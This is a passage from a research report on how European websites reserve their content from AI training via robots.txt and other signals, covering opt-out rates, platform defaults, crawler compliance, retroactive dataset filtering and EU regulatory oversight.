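The count excludes sites that block every crawler, because such a rule doesn't mention AI. Including them would have raised the range to 1.19–4.03%.

Named crawlers and Content Signals were the main mechanism for more than 93% of opt-outs in every country. TDMRep, the protocol designed for Article 4, was the main mechanism for at most 1.73%. *From robots.txt to ai.txt* (Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues, 2026) also found that robots.txt was dominant on about 4 million domains worldwide and that ai.txt was only starting to appear, especially on technology sites.

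Among sites that block AI crawlers by name, the share that name only one company's crawlers ranges from 20% in Poland to 42% in Slovakia. Under the Amsterdam ruling, such an opt-out may not reserve rights against anyone else.

Lawenda checked terms of service separately, on a random sample of 8,000 sites per country. Explicit opt-outs from mining or AI training appeared in the terms of at most 0.092% of sites. The legal dispute about plain-language terms still matters, because the Hamburg case concerned a general ban on automated access, and such clauses are common. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited the websites behind three large training datasets and found terms restricting crawling or AI on 51.2% of the 2,000 largest sources and on 15.7% of a random sample. If courts accepted a general ban on crawling as a reservation, the number of opt-outs would be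 many times higher.

The European count is probably accurate for the signals it covers. Blind labels matched the classification on 299 of 300 sites, although a language model produced the labels. A separate check for missed opt-outs was less conclusive, and the crawler could have missed up to about a quarter of all opt-outs.

It could not detect blocks that a server or network applies without announcing them, which keep a crawler out but do not state a reservation of rights. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, found that these blocks are common on news sites. They sent requests under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and 486 of the reputable news sites they tested refused both. Fewer than half of those 486 had matching rules in robots.txt.

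### Who wrote the opt-outs

To find out who had written each robots.txt file, Lawenda compared it with the templates of known vendors and searched for identical copies on other sites. This gave four groups:

- **Vendor default:** the platform or hosting company writes the opt-out unless the owner changes it.
- **Vendor option:** the vendor offers the opt-out, and the owner has to switch it on.
- **Shared file:** at least two sites have exactly the same file, which suggests a plugin or a copied list.
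- **Individual file:** no match, so the owner may have written it.

Vendor defaults produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. Individual files were the largest group in Poland (42%), Hungary (51%) and Germany (58%).

Software had apparently generated many of the individual files too, 43% of them according to the labels. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences, such as the site's own domain name, the share of all reachable sites with an individual file fell to between 0.23% and 0.44%. Perhaps two to four owners in a thousand had written their own opt-out, and some of those files may still come from tools that the comparison missed.

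Whether owners have to act makes an enormous difference.

| Vendor | What the owner has to do | Share of the vendor's sites that opt out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish shop platform | Switch the opt-out off | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a shop platform | Switch the opt-out off | 60.3% in the Czech Republic, 62.4% in Slovakia, 67.0% in Hungary |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Switch the opt-out on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
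| Squarespace, a website builder | Switch the opt-out on | 0.19% |

The lowest opt-out rate where opting out is the default is nearly thirty times the highest rate where it is an option. This was not an experiment, and a Polish shop may differ from a photographer's portfolio on Squarespace in ways that affect the choice. Cloudflare's customers can also block AI crawlers in its network, which does not appear in robots.txt, so more of them may object than the table shows. But differences between customers are unlikely to explain most of a gap this large, and the gap fits what researchers have long known about defaults in other areas, such as privacy settings.

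### One Czech shop platform

Of the reachable Czech sites on the list, 3.82% opt out. Nearly four in five of these are shops that carry Shoptet's standard line, `search=yes, ai-train=no`. Without this template, the Czech rate falls to 0.84%, close to the level in the other countries once their own largest source of opt-outs is removed.

The calculation assumes that none of these shops would have opted out on their own. Some owners would presumably have found another way to object, but there would be few of them, because people rarely switch on an optional setting.

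The line was also new. In archived copies of 25 sampled shops, it was added to 23 between early August and mid-September 2026, which suggests that Shoptet introduced it in a single release. If little else changed, the Czech opt-out rate more than quadrupled within a few weeks, and hardly any shop owners had to do anything.

Shoptet offers separate settings for search, AI answers and training. By default it allows search, leaves AI answers unset and refuses training. Lawenda reports that a trial shop opened on 5 November 2026 had these values preselected. About 1% of the shops carry a line that permits all uses. Nobody can tell from the files how many of the other owners removed that line deliberately.

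The default also explains most of the difference between countries. In Lawenda's models, the Czech rate is 3.24 percentage points above the German rate, but the difference shrinks to 0.33 points after adjusting for the platform each site uses. For Slovakia, it falls from 2.36 points to 0.38. The Czech copyright act requires online opt-outs to be machine-readable and the Slovak act does not specify a form, yet websites in the two countries look much alike because Shoptet serves both. A platform's product decision clearly had a large effect, but five countries are too few to establish that the wording of the law has none.

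### The sites missing from Common Crawl

Researchers often use Common Crawl to find out which websites exist, since most domain registries don't publish their lists. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block its crawler, CCBot, rarely enter the archive. Researchers who take their list of domains from the archive therefore never visit most of these sites or count their opt-outs.

The Slovak registry does publish its full list of registered domains, which let Lawenda measure the error. He drew 10,000 of the 493,505 domains at random and could reach 7,787 of the sampled domains.

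| Slovak sites in the random sample | On the Common Crawl list | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable sites | 2,010 | 5,777 |
| All opt-outs | 2.94% | 4.78% |
| Opt-outs that block CCBot | 0.35% | 2.75% |
| Opt-outs that do not name CCBot | 2.59% | 2.03% |

Across the whole sample, 4.30% of sites opted out, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The Common Crawl list missed roughly a third of the opt-outs. Sites that block CCBot account for this, since other opt-outs were no more common among unlisted sites than listed ones.

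The list also gave a misleading picture of who opts out. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 Slovak sites that used this file were missing from the list. Shoptet's line does not block CCBot, so Shoptet shops stayed on the list. As a result, vendor defaults made up 71% of opt-outs on the list but 30% in the random sample, while individual files made up 22% on the list and 47% in the sample. The Czech figure of 78% is probably too high for the same reason, but estimating by how much would require a Czech registry sample.

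The Polish data show the same pattern. Lawenda extended the Polish list with older crawls and with domains he found through links. Of the linked domains, 7.78% opted out, compared with 1.32% of sites from the three recent crawls he also used for other countries. This makes Poland's overall rate of 2.08% hard to compare with those of its neighbours.

All five national rates are therefore likely too low, but the true rates are probably still small. Even if every country's list missed a third of the opt-outs, as Slovakia's did, the Czech rate would be below 6% and the German rate about 1%.

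### Why published rates run from 1% to 60%

The German figures alone span half of that range. Only 0.70% of Germany's listed sites opt out, compared with 31.3% of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular. Lawenda measured both groups in the same month with the same definition, so differences in method cannot explain the gap. In all five countries, sites on a popularity ranking opted out 3.6 to 13.0 times as often as the rest. These ranked sites made up only about 1% of the total.

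Studies of worldwide samples find the same pattern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, fetched robots.txt from the million most visited sites in September 2025. Of these sites, 10.6% disallowed OpenAI's GPTBot, rising to 25.2% among the top thousand. Longpre and colleagues found a similar contrast in April 2024 between the largest sources of training text (26.5%) and a random sample (3.4%). Startups are close to the bottom of the range. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, a November 2026 count, found that 18 of 569 startup websites (3.2%) blocked at least one training crawler.

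HasData's *The AI Crawler Block Index* (2026) used the same method to check popular sites and news publishers in July 2026, and found that the publishers blocked AI crawlers about five times as often. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, and by the end of that year 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to Fletcher's Reuters Institute factsheet, *How many news websites block AI crawlers* (2024). Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites blocking AI crawlers rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% in May 2025.

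Two studies of news sites report different blocking rates because they measure different things. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti looked at news outlets of every quality and found that 34.2% blocked one AI crawler, GPTBot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues looked at reputable outlets with a robots.txt file and found that 60.0% blocked at least one of 63 AI crawlers. Among outlets with a good record of factual reporting, both studies put the share blocking GPTBot between 52% and 56%.

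Researchers also count general blocks differently. *The AI Bots That ~140 Million Websites Block the Most* (Stox, 2025), an analysis for the marketing software company Ahrefs, found that 5.89% of sites blocked GPTBot, but only 0.5% blocked it by name. It also found that 5.53% blocked an obscure crawler called Kangaroo Bot, which almost none of those sites can have had in mind. Most of the sites that blocked GPTBot had blocked crawlers in general. A general block may keep training crawlers out, but it is weak evidence that the site's owner made a decision about AI.

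*State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by the web-scraping company Zyte, goes further and concludes that nearly four in ten popular sites effectively block AI crawlers. Only 12.7% block them by name, while the other 27.2% supposedly block all bots. The second figure is hard to reconcile with Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's finding that only 4.0% of the top million sites block Google's search crawler. The 27.2% probably includes sites that close a few folders to all bots and leave the rest open, so the 12.7% is more credible.

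| Study | Date | Sites | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawenda | October 2026 | Listed sites in five EU countries | Any explicit opt-out from AI training | 0.70% to 3.82% |
| *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* | 2026 | 569 startup sites | Block on at least one training crawler | 3.2% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | Random sources of training data | Full block on at least one AI organisation | 3.4% |
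| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Million most visited sites | Full block on GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Longpre and colleagues | April 2024 | 2,000 largest sources of training data | Full block on at least one AI organisation | 26.5% |
| Reuters Institute | End of 2023 | Top news sites in ten countries | Block on OpenAI's crawlers | 48% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | May 2025 | Reputable news sites with a robots.txt | Full block on at least one AI crawler | 60.0% |

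News publishers clearly make many of these choices themselves, using the opt-out much as its drafters intended. In July 2024, 26 reputable news sites changed their rules to exclude PerplexityBot completely, a month after reports that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt. Some publishers, including Le Monde and The Times, allow OpenAI's crawlers but exclude others, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute to licensing deals.

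It is less clear why small sites rarely opt out. Their owners may not know that they can, or how. They may also want AI assistants to mention their business, or may not mind training. Lawenda had no data on owners' resources or wishes, so the low rate doesn't show whether most of them consent or would object if asked.

### Government, library and research sites

Nobody appears to have systematically counted opt-outs on the websites of European public bodies. The closest available figure comes from Zyte, which sampled 100 heavily visited government sites from around the world and found that 10% blocked an AI crawler by name. Its samples for other public-interest sectors also contained 100 sites each.

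| Sector | Sites that block AI crawlers by name |
|---|---|
| Libraries | 8% |
| Government | 10% |
| Science | 10% |
| Education | 15% |
| Reference | 17% |
| Newspapers, for comparison | 64% |

Each site accounts for one percentage point, so the difference between libraries and government could easily be chance, though the difference between these two groups and newspapers could not. The samples also consist of popular sites. If popularity matters for public bodies as it does for other sites, small town halls and local archives opt out less often than these figures suggest.

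Stox reports a very different figure of 42% for "law and government", but this is a poor guide to what governments do. The category mixes public bodies with legal websites, and the count seems to include general blocks. Stox also does not explain which sites the percentage covers, and they can hardly be the same 140 million sites that average 5.89%.

Academic studies categorise sites in ways that make the answer hard to find. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found GPTBot blocked on 9.0% of education sites, which is roughly consistent with the Zyte figures, but they grouped government sites with news sites. Longpre and colleagues labelled government and academic sites separately and concluded that news, forums and social media were driving the restrictions.

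No one appears to have measured opt-outs among research repositories, the archives where universities publish papers and data. In the closest work, *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*, Shearer and Walk (2025) surveyed repositories about crawlers that disrupt their services. A repository that limits traffic to reduce server load may have no objection to AI training.

A researcher could fill part of the gap with little work by matching Lawenda's published classification of every listed site against official lists of ministries, libraries and museums. This would still miss open-data portals on subdomains, because Lawenda's study has only one entry per registered domain. A useful study would also record the data's licence, since a block on a site full of CC BY statistics has little legal effect.

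### Whether a default is anyone's decision

The strongest argument for vendor defaults is that the law already sets a default. Under Article 4, developers may mine a site if its owner does nothing. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, call this "opt-in by default" and argue that it reverses the normal copyright rule of asking permission first and leaves individual creators with more paperwork than they can keep up with. A Czech shop owner who has never heard of text and data mining has not chosen either to allow it or to refuse it. Shoptet's default protects that owner's photographs and product descriptions but lets the owner change the setting.

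A platform can also maintain an opt-out better than most of its customers, because it can add a new crawler to thousands of files at once. But a mistake affects all of those files too. *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, a 2024 study of artists' websites and their hosts, lists the crawlers that Squarespace blocked when a customer turned on its AI setting. The list included two names associated with Anthropic, `anthropic-ai` and `Claude-Web`, but not ClaudeBot, the crawler that Anthropic documented. Anthropic told Longpre and colleagues that the first two were not its crawlers.

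The argument against default opt-outs is that a website owner who never saw the setting has hardly made an express reservation, and may not hold the rights to the manufacturer's photographs in the shop. Courts have not settled whether such defaults are valid. If they reject them, most of the opt-outs on the Czech list could lose their legal effect at once.

Defaults can also contradict what a site owner wants, which matters particularly for open data. The German hosting company PixelX adds an AI opt-out to every hosted site that has no robots.txt. Suppose a volunteer group uses such a host to publish local biodiversity records under CC BY and hopes everyone will use them, including AI developers. The licence permits training, but crawlers that respect the host's opt-out will skip the site, and the volunteers may never notice.

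Such defaults protect content well but give owners little control. An owner who doesn't know about a setting cannot use it to bargain, make an exception for researchers or invite re-use. The same is true of owners whose platform writes no opt-out, leaving their sites open to crawlers without any decision on their part. In both cases the platform influences the outcome more than the owner, who was meant to make the choice under the law. Lawenda points out that a few platforms' defaults could also change how much Czech, Slovak and Hungarian text remains available for training models in those languages.

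Asking the owner directly is a better compromise. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked customers who add a new domain whether they want to block AI crawlers. A question during registration reaches people who would never look for the setting, and the answer reflects a choice someone made. This would suit a data portal or a museum better than blocking or allowing crawlers by default, if the question separates training from search and research. No one has yet surveyed owners on hosted platforms on whether they know their current setting.

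Until someone does, the Commission should be careful about treating the number of sites that use a signal as a measure of the signal's popularity among rightholders. Content Signals accounted for 81% of Czech opt-outs in October 2026, mainly because Shoptet had adopted them a few weeks earlier.

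## Whether crawlers and training datasets respect the signal

An opt-out works only if crawlers and developers act on it. In the most careful test so far, the best-known training crawlers obeyed robots.txt. But a developer can train on a page without visiting the website, by using an old crawl, a copy on another site or a dataset that somebody else collected. The website's own records won't show this.

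### Crawlers on two test websites

In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues set up two small websites and logged every request. One site's robots.txt disallowed all crawlers, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from their own pages and waited from September 2024 to March 2025 to see which crawlers visited. In November 2024 they also asked AI assistants to open pages on the sites.

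| Visitor | What it did |
|---|---|
| Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent, OAI-SearchBot | Obeyed robots.txt |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Read robots.txt and ignored it |
| ChatGPT-User, unprompted | Visited once without reading robots.txt |
| The built-in assistants of ChatGPT and Meta, on request | Obeyed robots.txt |
| 23 third-party crawlers used by apps in ChatGPT's store, on request | One obeyed, 20 never requested robots.txt, and two requested it rarely or incorrectly |

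This is good news for a data holder who mainly wants to keep out Common Crawl or the training crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, the test covered only two obscure sites on one server. The researchers identified crawlers by their names and internet addresses, so they could not have recognised an AI company's crawler disguised as an ordinary browser.

Crawlers comply less often as the rules become stricter. Tools that analyse websites for search marketing comply most often, search engine crawlers are among those that comply least, and AI crawlers fall in between. Some apparent violations come from malicious bots that use a reputable crawler's name. A museum whose log shows "GPTBot" requesting a forbidden page should therefore check whether the request came from one of the IP addresses that OpenAI publishes.

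Tests based on server logs can't show whether Google respects Google-Extended or whether a company respects the shared training token. Both signals concern how a page is used after a crawler fetches it, which server logs don't record.

### Pages fetched to answer a question

Companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies when a user's question triggers a visit to a website. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), OpenAI says "robots.txt rules may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person starts the request. Anthropic makes no such exemption, and xAI's documentation does not address the point. ChatGPT's assistant obeyed robots.txt in the November 2024 test, but that result is a poor guide to what it does now.

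Fetches triggered by users' questions increased more than 15-fold on Cloudflare's network during 2025. By the middle of that year, they made up about a fifth of the AI bot traffic on Fastly, another delivery network.

Fetching a page to answer a question differs from training on it, but the AI company may keep the copy after the question is answered. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse fetched pages across different users' accounts. This saves the website some traffic, but it also means that the site's log shows fewer visits than the number of times the assistant has used the page.

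Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs* gives a European figure for visits to pages that robots.txt disallowed. The figure is weak evidence because TollBit sells publishers tools for charging AI companies, and the 15% could refer to bots or to individual requests. It supports the claim that such visits happen, but not an estimate of how many opt-outs fail.

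### Why so few requests are for robots.txt

In a more recent count, the AI visibility firm ScalePost tracked more than 50 publisher properties and recorded roughly a billion requests in 30 days from crawlers operated by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Abu-Fadel reported in November 2026 that 0.15% of these requests were for robots.txt.

A crawler can comply with robots.txt without reading the file before every page. Under the current standard, it may generally use a saved copy for up to 24 hours. A compliant crawler that fetches 10,000 pages from one site in a day may therefore request robots.txt only once, which is 0.01% of its requests.

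0.15% of a billion requests is 1.5 million a month. Across 50 properties, that averages about 1,000 a day for each one, or one every minute and a half. Even if some properties have several subdomains, each with its own file, that is more than enough for a few companies' crawlers to stay up to date.

ScalePost's count doesn't prove that crawlers comply either, because the average could hide one that never checks robots.txt. To show a violation, a publisher would have to match a request for a forbidden page with the version of robots.txt in force at the time. It would also need to allow for the 24-hour delay and confirm who sent the request. Few small organisations keep the records this requires, although archiving each version of the file with its date would be an easy first step.

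### Artists who wanted to opt out

Artists expect crawlers to behave worse than the well-known ones did in the test. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, most of them professionals. More than 97% wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After the researchers explained it to those artists, 77% of them doubted that AI companies would respect it.

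The survey probably overstates how strongly artists in general feel. It recruited through artists' own networks, over half the participants were in North America, and 71% of those who had taken some action against AI already used Glaze, a tool that alters images to make them harder to imitate. The survey is better evidence of the practical obstacles to using robots.txt. Of 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 had no control over the file.

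The researchers then examined 1,182 artists' websites, taken from the directories of two American associations. More than three-quarters used one of eight hosting services, most of which did not let customers edit robots.txt. Squarespace offered a simple button for refusing AI crawlers, which 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had switched on. Among ordinary Squarespace sites in the five European countries that Lawenda studied, 0.19% had done so. The two samples differ in country and date as well as profession, but the gap suggests that owners with a strong objection are far more likely to find the setting.

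### Blocking crawlers instead of asking them

An owner who doesn't trust crawlers to obey the signal can control access with a network-level block, where the server recognises the crawler and returns an error or a challenge instead of the page. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a new web protocol, notes that robots.txt is not access control and provides no enforcement on the server.

Liu and colleagues found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawler names in this way in October 2024. Only 2% of those sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt. An unannounced block reserves no rights, so a site that also wants to reserve its rights needs both measures.

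A firewall can't keep a page out of Google's or Apple's AI training without also removing the page from search, because it can't act on a name such as Google-Extended. A health agency that needs to appear in Google Search therefore has to rely on Google to keep its word about training.

### How a reserved page still reaches a dataset

Suppose a museum blocks every AI crawler in December 2026. Common Crawl may have copied its online catalogue in 2019, when the museum had no objection. Other groups filter Common Crawl's archives into training sets such as FineWeb, which developers can download. A company that downloads such a set in 2027 can obtain the catalogue without sending a request to the museum.

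*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) explains that Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, but only as the file stands on the day of the crawl. If the museum opts out later, its pages are excluded from future crawls but remain in earlier ones. The museum can ask Common Crawl to delete those pages, but even a complete deletion would not affect the copies that developers have already downloaded or the datasets that others have built from them.

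The law may not require more. The Hamburg appeal court judged LAION's copies by the technology available when LAION made them, which suggests that the date of copying matters. Article 4 also lets miners keep their copies for as long as mining requires. A rightholder could argue that each new training run makes fresh copies, and that the developer needs permission at the time of that copying. No European court appears to have ruled on that argument.

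Even when crawlers respect a site's opt-out, they can collect copies of its text from other websites. Fan and colleagues took FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every document from sites that disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025. They then searched the remaining documents for passages of 50 consecutive words that also appeared on three of the sites that had opted out.

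| Website that had opted out | Documents with a matching passage, before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The share with a New York Times passage fell by only a quarter. The researchers read some of the remaining matches and found that many came from other sites that had republished the newspaper's text. The other two rows are weaker evidence because Medical Xpress republishes material from elsewhere and most of the Stack Exchange matches were references to other websites.

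If a volunteer project opts out of training but 40 mirror sites still host its maps, removing its domain from a dataset may achieve very little.

Companies can also get data from intermediaries. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025), a paper on contract law, calls robots.txt leaky because it disallows only direct scraping, which leaves an obvious workaround. Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of the advertising company Raptive made the same complaint about the shared training token. He called it "window dressing" because the four companies behind it have not promised to stop buying from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl.

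A company that buys a dataset needs its own legal basis for training on it, as does a company that uses LAION's list. But the seller may have discarded the web addresses, which would leave even a careful buyer with no robots.txt to check.

### A model that applied later opt-outs to older crawls

The Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS have shown that a developer can check for opt-outs retroactively. In September 2025 they released Apertus, a family of language models with up to 70 billion parameters and public training data, code and methods. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report, describes a filter that the team calls "robots.txt with hindsight".

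1. The team ranked websites by how much text they contributed to two large collections made from Common Crawl, and selected the top million English and the top million non-English domains.
2. It downloaded the robots.txt file of every selected site that was still reachable, as it stood in January 2025.
3. It checked each file for rules aimed at a list of AI crawlers.
4. If a site now blocked them, the team deleted the blocked content from the whole collection, including pages crawled as early as 2013.

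The filter removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process. This is much more than a narrow reading of Article 4 requires, and it shows that an opt-out can be applied retroactively at this scale, despite claims that it can't.

The method can miss opt-outs, however. The team treated content as usable when a site's robots.txt file was unavailable. That is reasonable for a site that closed years ago, but the rule would also have covered a site whose server refused the team's request. The filter looks for the names of AI crawlers. Neither Shoptet's line, `ai-train=no`, nor TDMRep names any, so the filter would probably overlook most of the opt-outs on the Czech list.

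In October 2026 the team released a second version that also processes images and sound. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that they applied the same filter to pictures where they could. One collection, MINT-1T, records the address of the page on which each picture appeared. Keeping only material from websites whose robots.txt the team had on file would have removed roughly 96% of the collection. Deleting only material from websites known to have opted out removed about 2%.

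The team chose the second rule. So for at least 94% of the collection, nobody had checked whether the website's owner objected, and the team kept the pictures because it knew of no objection. Some owners may well have reserved their rights in a way the team never saw.

Other image datasets keep only the address of the server that stores the picture, or the name of an older dataset. Photographs from a museum's website may be stored on a commercial image host, whose robots.txt does not reflect the museum's wishes. In such cases Xu and colleagues recorded that they could not filter by domain, and did not treat the hosting service as the owner. A reservation inside the image file might have helped if it had remained there.

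The team also checked licences and left out parts of datasets that were limited to non-commercial use or research, or that required re-users to share under the same licence. A CC BY-NC notice therefore worked as an opt-out for this developer, although Creative Commons holds that it isn't one in law. The datasets that the project prepared and released itself include ones named after NASA, the Smithsonian and swisstopo, Switzerland's national mapping agency. Openly licensed public data is more valuable to a developer that follows such rules, because the developer can use it without guessing what the publisher wants.

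### Why a trained model cannot drop a work

Apertus also shows what happens when a site opts out after training. The team built version 1.5 by continuing to train the finished 1.0 models. If a site first blocked AI crawlers in the spring of 2025, the filter can keep its pages out of the new training data, but the 1.0 models had already been trained on them, and version 1.5 started from those models' parameters.

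A developer cannot find a museum's catalogue in a trained model and delete it, because no particular set of parameters corresponds to the catalogue. During training, each page slightly changes a very large number of parameters, and later pages change the same ones again. Researchers are developing "unlearning" methods that try to suppress what a model learned from particular material, but it is hard to establish that nothing remains. Retraining from scratch without the catalogue is certain to remove it, but costs nearly as much as the original training, so no developer would do it for one museum.

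Developers can reduce how much a model memorises. The Apertus team used a technique called Goldfish loss. During training, a language model normally learns to predict every next token, but with this technique it skips about 2% of them. It never learns to predict the skipped tokens, so it tends to go wrong when reproducing a long passage. This should reduce the risk of the kind of copying that the Munich court found in ChatGPT. It also makes a breach harder to detect, since near-verbatim output is the best evidence most rightholders can hope for.

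### What models lose without the reserved pages

Developers would have a strong motive to ignore opt-outs if models performed much worse without the reserved material. Fan and colleagues compared a model trained on everything with one trained without the opted-out sites, and call the difference in performance the "data compliance gap". The models differed only in their training data, and each had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. A third model's training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, whether or not they had opted out.

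| Test | All data | Without opted-out sites | Also without news publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten general-knowledge tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Questions about facts in New York Times articles | 28.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 |

The models trained with and without the opted-out sites have practically the same general scores. Fan and colleagues think smaller publishers and republished articles filled the gaps. The models without the opted-out sites did somewhat worse on facts from New York Times articles. When the researchers gave them the opening of an article, the longest passage they reproduced was on average about 8% shorter.

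The filtered models were also worse at resisting false claims and at recalling facts from tables, lists and databases. The researchers link the poorer recall to the loss of scientific and biomedical pages. This finding may interest publishers of structured data, since it is tentative evidence that prose from other sources is a poor replacement for a well-organised table.

Excluding opted-out sites caused the clearest loss in medicine. The researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without opted-out sites, then gave it a final round of training with or without the opted-out medical sites. Including these sites raised its score on biomedical research questions from 61.4 to 63.0, and on public-health and science claims from 44.5 to 46.9. After a much shorter training run, the biomedical score had fallen slightly, so the benefit may appear only once a model has learned enough to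 use the material.

I would be careful about applying the general result to today's leading models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is tiny, and both versions scored 32% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge where guessing gives 25%. Models that score so close to chance are unlikely to show what specialist sources would have added. The researchers acknowledge that larger models might behave differently. Three of them also lead the Apertus project, so they had an interest in finding that compliance barely reduces performance, though the finding is consistent with their later decision to train at full scale without the opted-out sites.

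If developers lose so little by respecting opt-outs, they have little excuse for ignoring them. But a developer that loses almost nothing by leaving out a website also has no reason to negotiate with its owner. A medical publisher with unique material is in a better position to negotiate than a general news site. An agency with the only complete series of some measurement may be too, provided it holds rights it can reserve.

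### What the public summaries show

A rightholder who suspects a breach can start with the summary of training content that the AI Act requires. Under the Commission's template, published in July 2025, providers must name their crawlers, describe how they behave, give the period of collection and explain what they did to respect reservations. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

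The list will be useful to a large newspaper, which will have good grounds for a complaint if its domain appears even though its robots.txt has refused AI crawlers since 2023. Most data holders will not find their domains in it, because nine in ten scraped domains do not have to be listed. A local archive with 300 catalogue pages will almost certainly be among those, so it cannot conclude from being absent that the provider did not scrape its site.

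The list gives domains and not pages, so a site that reserved only its photographs and finds its domain listed can't tell whether the company took the photographs or the visitor information. Material copied to another website counts towards that website's domain. The list also helps little with intermediaries, because a provider must name the main public datasets it used but can give just a general description of a private dataset that isn't publicly known. Providers whose models were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

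Providers could disclose much more, as the Apertus team did. It published documentation that follows the EU template and a list of every training dataset with its version and licence. Anyone with the skills can download the same data and search it for a particular website. A commercial provider might reasonably object to publishing its whole dataset, but it could let domain owners ask whether their domains are in it, which would help a small archive more than a longer public list would.

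### Enforcement by the AI Office

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a provider to change its practices and restrict the model's sale in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are better suited to addressing a general failure than a single infringement. If a provider's crawler recognised robots.txt but ignored every other widely used protocol, the Office could challenge the policy without proving that the company had copied any particular work. It could also ask for internal records of how the provider filters the datasets it buys, which a museum could not get from a summary. Because the Office doesn't check training data work by work, it is unlikely to settle whether the data included one archive's photographs.

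Rightholders cannot make the Office act, either. The Act gives companies that build on a general-purpose model an express right to complain to the Office about the model's provider, but gives rightholders no equivalent. They can send the Office evidence, complain to a provider that has signed the code of practice, or sue. As of early December 2026, the Office does not appear to have published any decision about a provider's copyright policy, so it is unclear how strictly it will interpret the duty to identify reservations.

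### The draft data-protection guidelines

Privacy regulators may separately give robots.txt some force. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, adopted draft Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping for generative AI on 7 July 2026, and the consultation closed on 30 October. A four-page summary from October advises developers to avoid websites that block scraping with robots.txt, an ai.txt file or a CAPTCHA, according to Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*.

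The advice rests on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), not on copyright, so a publisher can benefit without being a rightholder. For example, a city may have no copyright in its council minutes that it could use to refuse training, but the minutes name residents who spoke. If the city's robots.txt blocks scraping, a developer that collects the minutes anyway will find it harder to argue that it kept its use of personal data to a minimum. The guidelines don't help with datasets that contain no personal data, such as a table of river levels.

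They also apply further along the supply chain than the code of practice's crawling commitments. Rijo reports that they cover developers who re-use a dataset that a data broker has already scraped. A developer that hires a scraper typically remains responsible, because it decides how and why to scrape.

The text is still a draft, and even final EDPB guidelines only explain how regulators understand the law. The summary refers to sites that *block* scraping. A site that uses only the shared training token still lets crawlers in and objects only to training, and it is uncertain whether regulators would treat that as a block. For a public body that publishes personal data, an ordinary Disallow rule on the relevant folder is therefore safer, although it will also keep out search engines unless the body exempts them.

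## What public institutions and open-data projects report

A ministry that publishes under an open licence has already given AI developers permission to train on its data, but their models may still learn little from it. Researchers have studied this most closely in the UK, where the government's main website uses the Open Government Licence.

### What models know about British government data

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a London organisation that promotes open data, described two experiments in early 2025. In one, researchers used an unlearning technique to suppress what several language models had learned from government websites. The models' inaccuracy rose by 42.6%, which would raise an error rate of 10% to about 14%. In one test, models gave people wrong information about whether they could claim Child Benefit. Because unlearning is imprecise, it may also have suppressed what the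 models had learned about benefits from charities and newspapers, so the figure could overstate how much the models' accuracy depended on the government's own pages.

In the other experiment, the researchers asked models for specific statistics from data.gov.uk, the government's open-data portal. The result was very different, with only five of 195 queries producing the official figure. Crawlers had visited the portal, since Common Crawl held 13,556 of its pages as of April 2024.

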